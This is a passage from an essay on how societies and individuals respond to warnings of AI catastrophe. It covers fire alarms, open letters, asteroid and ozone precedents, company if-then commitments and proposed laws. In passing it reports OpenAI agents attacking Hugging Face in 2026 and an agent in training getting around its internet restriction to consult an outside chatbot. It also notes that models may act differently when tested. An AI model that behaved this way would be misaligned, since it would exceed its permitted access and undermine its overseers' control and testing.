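Grace's most useful observation is that people designed fire alarms, chose how much smoke should set them off, and taught children to line up outside when they ring. If AI has no such alarm, that may be because nobody has made one.

She proposes picking a measure of risk, deciding in advance what particular people must do when it reaches a certain level, and getting someone with authority to back the arrangement. The measure need not be very accurate. Yudkowsky had predicted that if anyone proposed an alarm, the next person would propose something completely different. Such disagreement is a real obstacle for an alarm that depends on expert consensus, but less of one for an alarm backed by authority, because students leave a dormitory when the alarm sounds without first agreeing on how much smoke is dangerous. Setting formal triggers of this kind is a job for governments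 and companies.

An easier way is to get respected people to say publicly that they are worried. Grace thinks the news that Stephen Hawking considers AI a problem is more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's victory was, because with Hawking somebody else has taken responsibility for judging the danger.

There is some evidence that revealing hidden opinions changes behaviour. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) studied drinking among new students at a university, where students may overestimate how comfortable others are with heavy drinking. Some students discussed pluralistic ignorance, and others discussed how individuals make decisions when drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking significantly less than the second. They also seemed to feel less bound by the drinking norm. But the results rely on self-reported drinking, and a conversation with classmates is likely to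 have more influence than a list of names on a website.

Open letters about AI are such lists. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. From then on, a civil servant who raised the subject could point to signatories who knew more about AI than her colleagues did. The statement contained no specific proposals, which probably helped it attract people who disagreed about what to do.

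In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and controllably. Hinton signed again, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama, also signed. Grace notes that a fear can become identified with one political side, which makes it easy for that side to express and hard for the other to share. Having signatories from both sides makes that a little less likely.

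The two lists of signatories suggest a trade-off between how specific a statement is and who will sign it. The vaguer statement made it respectable to worry about extinction, and the more specific one did the same for demanding a ban, but the people who would have to stop building did not sign the second.

A signature on a letter also shows what someone thinks, not what they will do. Readers can't tell whether people who haven't signed disagree, dislike the wording or never saw the letter. For an action that works only if many people join in, a conditional promise would be more informative. For example, engineers could promise to refuse a certain kind of project once a thousand others had made the same promise. No one would have to act first, so a group like the nine people in the smoky room could act together. This would still fail if too few of them were privately willing, but they would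 learn that too few were.

### What happened in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 was a warning shot. The damage was small compared with a catastrophe, but the behaviour resembled what people had been warning about.

Opinion among AI company leaders changed noticeably. Amodei reversed his position on a slowdown, and Altman and Musk called for one too. The attack was not the only cause, since Amodei was also reacting to faster AI progress. Some executives may already have held these views and only now felt able to express them.

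This went against one of Yudkowsky's predictions. In 2017 he imagined that prestigious heads of AI laboratories would still be writing articles about how foolish it was to worry about AGI, even when only its last piece was missing. Several of them were instead writing about how dangerous it was. He also allowed that the signs might become blatant very shortly before the end, so he could reply that the end is close. His view is hard to test because he can use it to explain both the leaders' silence and their alarm.

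He was right that people would keep disagreeing about the signs. He had mentioned one that sceptics would accept, an AI that seemed smart in conversation, but thought such an AI would already be an AGI. Chatbots now converse well enough to impress many people, who still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The summer's attack was also open to interpretation. Amodei saw the beginnings of something much worse, while the Breakthrough Journal described a set of faults that a company could fix. Both descriptions could be accurate. They disagree about how well companies will fix such faults in more capable systems, and one incident cannot settle that.

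Lennard and Karpf questioned the executives' motives, Trump refused to slow down, and a Chinese state newspaper was hostile to the idea.

Amodei published his proposal under his own name and the press reported it widely, which created something close to common knowledge. Anyone following AI now knew that the head of a leading company was worried, and knew that others knew it. A junior researcher could say the same thing at work with much less risk of looking foolish. But the refusals were equally public. Everyone also knew that the American president did not intend to slow down, so no company or government could assume that the others were about to act, as people can when they hear a fire alarm.

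Grace's account fits these months better than Yudkowsky's. Concern increased by stages, somebody prominent went first, others joined him, and people began to sort themselves into camps. This process may still be too slow, and Grace admitted that it didn't look "obviously up to the challenge". The early results, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait and the hotline between the United States and China, were modest. Yudkowsky could fairly call that continued failure, given how large Amodei said the danger was. But that would be a harsh verdict after only a few months, since Congress took longer over drug safety even with a bill already written.

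The effect on the wider public is harder to judge. Opposition to data centres was already growing before the executives spoke up, and someone can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity prices. A poll showing more worry about AI would also not show what people believe about one another. Pollsters would need to ask people whether they support a slowdown and how many others they think support it. If 60% were in favour and the average guess was 30%, pluralistic ignorance would still be widespread, and publishing the true figure might change what people were willing to say. If the average guess was also 60%, people would already know how much support there was, and the obstacle would have to be something else.

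Executives and heads of government already seem to be held back by something other than embarrassment. Trump gave no sign of privately wanting a slowdown. Amodei publicly called for one, and he objected to a full stop partly because he distrusted authoritarian states. An alarm can help people who agree about the danger and are afraid to say so, but it doesn't give rivals a reason to trust each other or a way to check what is happening in each other's data centres.

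## How institutions turn a warning into action

In January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, sent a cable to New York. An informant had told him that militia leaders wanted a list of all the Tutsi in the capital, and the man suspected they were planning an extermination. Dallaire wanted to seize the militia's hidden weapons within 36 hours. His superiors replied that a raid would exceed his mandate and told him to take the matter to Rwanda's president, whose own party ran the militia. The genocide began in April and killed about 800,000 people.

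Researchers who study war prevention call this the warning-response gap. In 1997, Alexander George and Jane Holl argued that better forecasts alone would not close the gap. A leader who takes a warning seriously has to make a hard decision, and so may prefer not to hear the warning.

### Where warnings get stuck

Dallaire had the evidence but needed permission from people thousands of miles away, who had seen peacekeepers killed in Somalia a few months earlier. Often the person who understands a danger can't act on it and has to persuade people in authority who know less about it. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos told the US Securities and Exchange Commission several times, starting in 2000, that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. The commission had the authority it needed, but its staff didn't follow up the evidence properly, and the fraud lasted until Madoff ran out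 of money in 2008.

Warnings also compete for attention. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor found that American officials had plenty of signs that Japan was about to attack somewhere. But these signs were mixed with many others that pointed to different places or meant nothing, and it was easy to pick out the ones that mattered only afterwards.

Sometimes nobody has the job of deciding what to do with a warning. This happened in July 2001, when an FBI agent in Phoenix noticed that several men of interest to investigators were taking flying lessons and suggested in a memo that the bureau check flight schools across the country. The 9/11 Commission found that the headquarters managers it was addressed to did not see the memo until after the attacks. The memo could not have exposed the plot by itself.

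Institutions also have to pay for protection before they know whether the disaster will happen. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant was designed for less than 6. Protection would have been expensive, and managers asked an engineering society to study the question further. In March 2011 a tsunami of roughly 15 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. The managers had an argument for waiting, because their engineers' figure relied on a disputed earthquake forecast, and Japanese courts later acquitted the executives of criminal negligence. But the study had no deadline that would have forced them to decide.

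Elected politicians have another reason to delay. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American disaster spending with election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage.

The best-known book on ignored warnings is *Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, two former White House security officials. Clarke had pressed the government to act against al-Qaeda before 2001. Clarke and Eddy call people whose correct warnings go unheeded "Cassandras", after the prophetess in Greek myth, and discuss cases including Madoff's fraud, Fukushima and Hurricane Katrina. They suggest judging a warning by the warning itself, the decision-makers, the person giving it and the critics. In their account, warnings often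 go unheeded because people dismiss a disaster that has never happened before, or because everyone with some responsibility assumes that someone else has more.

Clarke and Eddy then apply their questions to people whose warnings have not yet been proved right or wrong, among them Yudkowsky. Their method is better at explaining why officials ignored a warning than at showing which warnings are right. They chose their past cases because the disasters happened, and a confident expert with data and a difficult personality may also be wrong. Without a comparable set of experts whose warnings proved wrong, nobody can say how often someone who fits the description turns out to be right.

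### Deciding before the emergency

An institution that cannot reliably recognise a correct warning can still settle in advance what it will do if certain things happen. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated action. A complete one has five parts, which at the dam might look like this:

- **A measure.** A gauge records the height of the water.
- **A threshold.** The rule applies when the water reaches 40 metres.
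- **A named decision-maker.** The operator on duty is responsible, and a deputy takes over if she is away.
- **An action.** She opens the gates until the water falls to 35 metres.
- **A check.** An inspector who does not work for the dam compares the gauge records with the gate records and publishes the result.

Each part addresses a failure in the cases above. The measure and threshold separate this warning from all the others, and the named operator is responsible for it and already has the authority to act. Agreeing on the action in summer means nobody has to argue during a storm about the price of lost water. The trigger also keeps the operator from looking timid, just as the university rule does for students who leave a dormitory when the alarm rings.

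If one part is missing, the others may do little good. If a rule requires only "appropriate measures" at 40 metres, people will still have to argue on the night of the storm about what to do. Without an inspector, compliance depends on the honesty of a company that loses money whenever the gates open.

### The asteroid that missed

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile found an asteroid that had passed the Earth two days earlier. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, Borzych (2025) reports that three centres in the United States and Europe independently calculated its orbit and gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. Over the next month the estimate rose past 1%.

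The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a group of observatories and space agencies endorsed by the United Nations. Its rules already required it to issue a warning when an object more than about 10 metres across had over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. On 27 January 2025, the three centres agreed that the estimate had passed 1%. Two days later, the network's coordinating officer, Kelly Fast of NASA, notified the UN's space office and a planning group of space agencies, and the UN told its member states the next day. This was the first warning that the network had issued outside an exercise.

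IAWN's notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the chance of impact at 1.3%. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres wide and could cause a local disaster, with blast damage as far as 50 kilometres away. The notice also said the estimate might climb to "a couple tens of percent" by spring but would more likely fall back below 1%.

Astronomers can reasonably publish an asteroid's chance of impact and predict that it will fall. In a simplified case, they know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere on a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth, nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, covers 1.3% of that line. Better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid has not changed course. Further observations shorten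 the line again, and if the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4* quotes the European Space Agency as saying that estimates often rise and then fall in this way.

There is also a limit to how often a reliable estimate can climb. Of the asteroids whose estimates reach 10%, one in ten should hit. So if more than 13% of the asteroids estimated at 1.3% later reached 10%, more than 1.3% of them would hit, and the 1.3% estimate would have been too low.

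On 4 February the network's steering committee agreed when to notify governments again. According to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), it would do so if the estimate rose above 10%, the agreed threshold for planning on the ground, if the estimate fell below 1%, or if it was still above 1% when the asteroid became too faint to see that spring. Astronomers would then be unable to observe the asteroid until 2028.

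The space agencies' planning group met the next day. Its guidelines call for planning a space mission when an object wider than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years, and 2024 YR4 probably qualified. But the group decided it was too early to make specific recommendations and agreed to reconsider in late April or early May, when astronomers would have most of the data they were going to get.

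NASA's estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.28% the day after. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear, with the chance down to 0.004%.

The alarm was justified even though the asteroid will miss, because with a threshold of 1%, most warnings should be followed by a miss. The response to a warning matters, and here people mainly shared information and made observations with larger telescopes. These precautions cost little, so the cost-loss rule justifies taking them at a low probability. Evacuating the countries along the possible impact path, which ran from the eastern Pacific to South Asia, would have been a very expensive mistake at a 1.3% chance of impact, and nobody's rules called for it.

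The system did have gaps. Borzych reports that operators of a large radar in California might have ruled out an impact within days, but they were away for the holidays and learned of the asteroid's importance too late. During the January wildfires, which forced most of NASA's orbit analysts to evacuate, much of the work depended on one man in Idaho. By June the estimated chance of an impact on the Moon had risen to 4.3%, and the network had no instructions to monitor that at all. (IAWN's *2024 YR4* reports that new observations ruled it out in early 2026.)

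A trigger is also unusually easy to set for an asteroid, because several teams can calculate the probability of impact from public data and no company profits from keeping the asteroid on course. The rule required governments to pass on information, but it is still unknown whether they would have paid for a mission if that probability had reached 10%.

### Ozone and acting before certainty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs from spray cans and refrigerators were drifting into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine there. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. They had a mechanism from laboratory chemistry, but nobody had yet observed the ozone layer thinning. Many American shoppers stopped buying the sprays anyway, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them.

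After that, the evidence for serious ozone loss weakened before it grew stronger. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected continued CFC use to eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone. It lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, which no model had predicted.

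In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which would freeze the use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Researchers were still measuring the hole from aircraft that month and announced their first results, which strongly implicated chlorine, two weeks after the signing.

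Halving CFC use would not have been enough, but the treaty required governments to review the science regularly and let them tighten the limits. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely. A government that doubted the 1987 evidence could therefore accept a moderate cut, knowing that the next one would depend on what scientists found. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which reduced the advantage of staying out.

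DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had made a promise much like the commitments AI companies make today. In the 1970s it said it would stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It did not say what evidence would qualify or who would judge it. When three senators reminded the company of its promise in early 1988, its chairman replied in March that the evidence did not yet justify stopping. Later that month an international scientific panel reported that ozone had declined over the populated northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont announced it would phase out production. The promise probably made it harder for the company to refuse after the panel's report, but it had left DuPont free to decide when the evidence was sufficient.

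Phasing out CFCs was easier than preventing most catastrophes. A small number of companies made nearly all CFCs, the chemicals brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the large producers could expect to sell the substitutes. People could switch to a pump spray without giving up anything important, whereas replacing fossil fuels meant rebuilding whole economies. CFCs also accumulate in the air, so anyone can detect violations by sampling it, which isn't possible for AI training inside a company's data centre. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there took action.

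### If-then commitments by AI companies

AI developers began adopting triggers of their own in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains these "if-then commitments" in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to having certain protections in place if its model has a certain capability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to prevent customers from getting that help. Karnofsky (2024) adds that developers would delay deployment if the protections were not ready.

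Such a rule is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing on when AI will become dangerous. Someone who thinks the dangerous capability is 30 years away loses almost nothing by promising to act when it appears. The rule also gives companies a reason to test their models and develop the protections, and lets them keep working until the tests show a problem.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was the first prominent example. In it, the company said it would pause training or release if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons. The trigger worked as intended, and the measures were not too burdensome for the company.

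In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of the policy, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives two main reasons. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy had also discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration could lead to very expensive protections or even a pause.

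The second reason describes a real design fault. Anthropic both judged the tests and bore the consequences of the result, so it had a motive to find its models just below the threshold. One remedy would have been to let someone else judge. The first reason was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic also had rivals but made the promise anyway.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, supported the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that a large voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of such policies. He had hoped that they would become a minimum standard for later regulation and create common knowledge about whether AI systems were becoming dangerous. On LessWrong, a reader replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists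 the principle of not moving ahead when it would be dangerous among the commitments the company abandoned.

Both accounts of what people intended may be honest. But outsiders could not tell from the policy which promises Anthropic would keep when keeping them required sacrifices, and a trigger is largely meant to make that clear in advance.

OpenAI kept the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well as before release. According to Reuters, the company said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began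 releasing Astra to selected customers two days later, with its most powerful cyber abilities restricted to a small group of testers. Crossing the threshold led to restrictions, as the framework requires, but only to a brief pause.

OpenAI's larger pauses followed accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

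These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it wants to. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes Sanders's office as saying that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their words about pausing. That seems too harsh after August. But OpenAI chose when to stop and what the stop would cover, and only OpenAI can tell whether it has met the threshold of being "confident."

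### Voluntary promises and proposed laws

The American government has so far relied on cooperation. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June 2026 President Trump created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. In September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as focused on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Auditors could provide the independent check that company policies lack. But the accord has no legal force, and AP mentions no level of danger at which a company would have to act.

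Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stricter measures that same month. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that developers would also have to open their data centres and computer systems to the agency.

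The bill has a decision-maker, an action and a serious check, but its measure is poor. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that some chatbots already meet this standard, and a defence lawyer could list the tasks they still do badly. The other part of the definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability nobody can test both directly and safely. The head of the agency would decide which systems count as "advanced" for the pause and could adjust the threshold as the technology changed. This would keep the law up to date, but companies could lobby over where the threshold is set.

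| Measure | What sets it off | Who decides | What follows | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid warning | Over 1% chance of impact, object over 10 metres | IAWN | Notice to governments | Three orbit centres, using public data |
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge | Danger outrunning safeguards | Anthropic | Pause | Mainly Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Ability to attack well-defended systems unaided | OpenAI | Safeguards during development | Mainly OpenAI |
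| White House accord | No danger level reported | The companies | Safety audits | Internal and external auditors |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Broadly human-level ability, or ability to disempower humanity | New federal agency | Ban, with a pause on advanced AI | The agency, with criminal penalties |

As of early December 2026, the act was still a proposal. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it faced long odds in the Republican Congress. That Congress ends in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for the act, it would normally need four Republican senators to end debate.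 If Trump vetoed it, an override with all members present would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wilkins doubts that the bill can count on moderate Democrats.

Narrower bills have better prospects. AP lists proposals for mandatory incident reports, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems, though Congress has not agreed on which to include in legislation. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not yet endorsed the changes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees opportunities for bipartisan agreement but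 expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### The case against binding triggers

A binding trigger depends on an accurate measure of the danger. Tests of AI models can miss abilities that a user later draws out with better instructions, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A threshold also covers only dangers that someone anticipated. A company could pass every test of whether its models help with biological weapons and still lose control of its agents, as OpenAI did.

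Some critics think that triggers come too late by design. *There Is a Solution to AI’s Existential Risk Problem* notes that Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have supported if-then commitments. One reader replied to the piece by asking whether the plan is to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". Triggers can come too late if tests are infrequent. Suppose that a developer tests every six months and a model can go from harmless to dangerous in four. If the threshold is set exactly where the danger begins, the developer may not discover that the model has crossed it until two months or more afterward. The threshold therefore has to be lower, which will stop more harmless models.

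People may also redraw the line when they reach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests imagining what people would have promised in 2020, such as halting AI development if a system appeared to deceive its makers. It argues that AI models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list, and that companies should therefore pause. The thought experiment is a fair warning about shifting standards, but an imaginary promise is easy to make strict after the fact. In a laboratory test, "what looks like deceptive" behaviour can also range from a trivial error to a serious plan. If companies had signed that wording in 2020, they might have halted over something harmless and discredited such commitments.

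The asteroid case is the strongest argument for discretion. The asteroid's estimated size and probability of impact met the guidelines for planning a space mission, but the planning group was right to wait, because little would be lost by taking a few weeks for observations that could settle the question. A rule requiring the group to start planning immediately would have wasted some money. A rigid rule that required a more drastic action, such as shutting down an industry or launching a weapon, could do far more harm than the danger it was meant to prevent.

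Still, unlike TEPCO, the group said publicly what evidence it was waiting for and when it would look again, and telescopes were already collecting that evidence. Lawmakers could likewise require any official or company that overrides a trigger to publish its reasons within days and set a date for a new decision. They could also let an outside body reverse the override.

How binding a trigger should be also depends on what it sets off. Reporting an incident or giving inspectors access does little harm if the alarm is false, so the law can make those steps automatic at a low threshold. A long halt is very expensive, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a company will not keep a promise to bear that expense alone. A halt therefore needs a higher threshold, a judge who does not bear the expense, and rules that also bind the company's rivals. Lau and colleagues mention a proposal of roughly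 this kind from the business group Leadership Now Project. It would require incident reporting and authorize the government to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

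## What one person should do about a warning

Most people who hear a warning of catastrophe can vote, talk to people, choose a job and give money away, but they don't run a government, a company or a space agency. Their actions can seem like nothing against a risk to eight billion people, and many conclude that they may as well not bother.

### "I make no difference"

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon, in *Climate Change: Against Despair* (2014), finds two separate claims behind this conclusion. Some people think that nothing they do will make a difference. Others think that certain actions would make a difference, but that they are unable to take them. (These correspond to the two halves of efficacy.)

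McKinnon answers the first claim with an argument from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A torture machine has a thousand switches, and each seems to add too little current for the victim to notice. Yet he goes from feeling nothing to being in agony as all the switches are turned on. If no single switch changed how he felt, he would still feel nothing. So at least one switch must change how he feels, though nobody knows which. McKinnon applies the same reasoning to carbon emissions. If people's emissions together changed the climate, then some individual emissions made it worse, and anybody's might be among them.

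This proves that somebody's act matters, but not that any particular person's act is likely to. Suppose a senator moves a step closer to supporting a law for every thousand letters she receives. A voter who doesn't know the current count has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending the letter that moves her, so on average his letter moves her a thousandth of a step. But if she will move only after a million letters and will get five thousand, his letter has no effect.

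On the second claim, McKinnon follows the philosopher David Estlund, who says that a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed when she tried and didn't give up. So someone who can't bring herself to write to the senator is still able to write. Her reluctance is a bad excuse even if everyone else is just as reluctant.

McKinnon concludes that people should replace despair with hope because it is possible that they will make a difference. But she counts judging success extremely unlikely as despair, and success can be both possible and extremely unlikely, so its possibility alone doesn't show that despair is mistaken. She adds that hope improves the odds, as when a climber who believes she can jump a crevasse is more likely to clear it. But confidence won't get the climber across a crevasse ten metres wide, and she would do better to look for a way round.

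*In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* reports that most philosophers agree with McKinnon that despair about the climate is not a rational response. A few have defended it as a fitting way to take in how bad things are, and one that makes people stop and think. Someone could despair in this sense for a short time and still act on the warning afterwards.

### Eight hundred lives on average

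Whether a small chance is worth pursuing depends on how much is at stake. Suppose ten thousand people work to prevent an AI catastrophe and together cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Each person's equal share of that reduction is one in ten million. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that share saves 800 lives on average. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, it saves eight lives, which is more than most people ever save.

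This is a good answer to "why bother?", but it has serious weaknesses. Both starting figures are invented, and nobody could check them afterwards, because the world either survives or doesn't. Someone who says "one in ten million" has no better evidence than someone who says "one in ten billion", and the second figure would make the work worth less than one life. An equal share is also a poor estimate of what the next volunteer would add, since she might duplicate what others are doing or have the one skill they lack.

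The work could even increase the risk. If it has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by one in ten million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, it saves 80 lives on average. If those chances are reversed, it causes 80 deaths on average. This is a concern with AI because people who feared the technology helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, which critics think sped up the race.

Finally, the calculation can seem to excuse anything. Someone who believed his project was worth 800 lives could use the figure to justify fraud, or even killing a person who stood in his way. He would be causing certain harm for a benefit that he had only guessed at and had a motive to inflate. The figure is much safer when used to choose among honest and harmless ways to help.

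### "Death with Dignity" and "play to your outs"

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published the post in which he called survival "unattainable" and announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He defined dignity as whatever improves humanity's odds of survival, however low they are, so he was not advising people to give up, despite the strategy's name. He measured dignity in log odds, so each doubling of the odds earns one "bit" of it.

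On this scale, raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. The first saves 8,000 lives on average and the second about 1.3 billion. The scale is therefore a poor way to compare projects that face very different odds, but Yudkowsky meant it mainly to keep people motivated, since someone who sees almost no hope can still earn points. He knew that effort matters more when the chance of survival is closer to 50%, and wrote that he had worked hardest when he put it at around that level.

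Jeffrey Ladish disliked the phrase "dying with dignity" because it suggests to him a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he says his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. A player looking for outs is still trying to win, and a good one plans for the cases in which such a card turns up.

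Yudkowsky worried more about people who need hope and deceive themselves to get it. They assume whatever would make their plan work, because otherwise everyone dies, and then they make more assumptions for the same reason. Three such assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, leave a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Ladish acknowledges this danger and says that "playing to one's outs" may mean spending most of the time looking for them. The two disagree about which phrase will keep a person both hard-working and honest, and the answer probably varies by person.

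Someone who plays to an out should also allow for being wrong about how bad things are. Suppose she is 90% sure that ordinary careful work is hopeless and that only a gamble, with a 2% chance of success, could help. If she is wrong, careful work has a 50% chance of success and the gamble has none. Overall, careful work then has a 5% chance of success and the gamble has a 1.8% chance, so she should do the careful work even though she thinks it is probably hopeless.

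The disagreement about the odds matters more in practice than the one about the slogan. Karnofsky argues in *Success without dignity* that humanity's chance of survival isn't stuck near zero, that many outcomes are possible, and that luck might be enough. If he is right, modest improvements such as better tests and better security matter a great deal. On Yudkowsky's view, such improvements hardly change the probability of survival, and people need to be ready for some surprise that makes the problem easier.

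Yudkowsky and Ladish both reject drastic acts. Ladish says that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work. Yudkowsky says that desperate schemes usually do harm, and that people who lie for a good cause destroy the trust they will need if a real opportunity appears. One reader objected that anyone who values survival above everything should break an ethical rule if doing so improved the odds by even one in 100,000. But nobody can recognise such an act in advance, and a frightened person who has talked himself into violence is especially likely to be wrong. Attacking an AI company would be wrong whatever odds he calculated. It would also injure people, win the company public sympathy and discredit everybody who had warned peacefully.

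### What an emergency should change

People who call AI an emergency sometimes put the rest of their lives on hold. Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, thinks this is usually a mistake. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she says the right response depends on how long the emergency will last and how well a person knows what to do about it.

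Skipping a night's sleep makes sense if everything depends on the next five hours, but not if everything depends on the next year. Whether a person knows what to do matters just as much as how long they have. A woman who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage may be right to take a mind-numbing job with long hours, because she knows the money will solve the problem. If she knew of no solution, she would do better to protect things that help with many kinds of problems, such as her health, her friendships and her capacity to learn, since one of them may turn out to be what she needs.

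Salamon wouldn't have been surprised if the period of greatest AI risk had been two years away or more than thirty, but she bases her advice mainly on how little anybody knows about making AI safe. She wants people to keep their hobbies, and she particularly dislikes it when they shelve plans for love or children because of AI. She admits this last opinion is hard to justify, but she suspects that people who put aside their deepest goals also lose some of their ability to care about anything else.

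She had seen more burnout among people working on AI safety than she thought could be useful, some of it over internships that were unlikely to help. Her evidence is personal observation, but arithmetic supports her. Someone who works 80 hours a week for a 50-week year, then burns out and quits, has worked 4,000 hours. A colleague who works 45 hours a week for five years works 11,250, though only 2,250 of those hours count if everything is decided in the first year. Even if exhausted people worked as well as rested ones, the 80-hour schedule would be better only for someone more than 81% sure that the first year will be decisive.

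AI has advanced quickly since 2022, so a short sprint is easier to defend now than it was then. It still needs an end date and a task that will plausibly help.

### From learning to refusing

The actions open to one person differ in how much they depend on other people, and learning hardly depends on them at all. Somebody who reads a warning and its best critics can find out whether it is conditional and which actions might help. She is then less likely to make the problem worse. But she may keep reading and never act, so she should set a date for deciding what to do.

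She can also prepare, mostly on her own. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* suggests spending "perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds" on cheap measures that would help in many emergencies, then going back to prevention. A store of food and water would help if a cyberattack cut off the power or stopped card payments for a week, though getting to know the neighbours might help more.

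Mentioning a warning to a friend is easy and may reveal that he was worried too. Writing to a member of parliament is more useful if the writer asks for something specific, such as compulsory incident reporting, because the member can then say yes or no.

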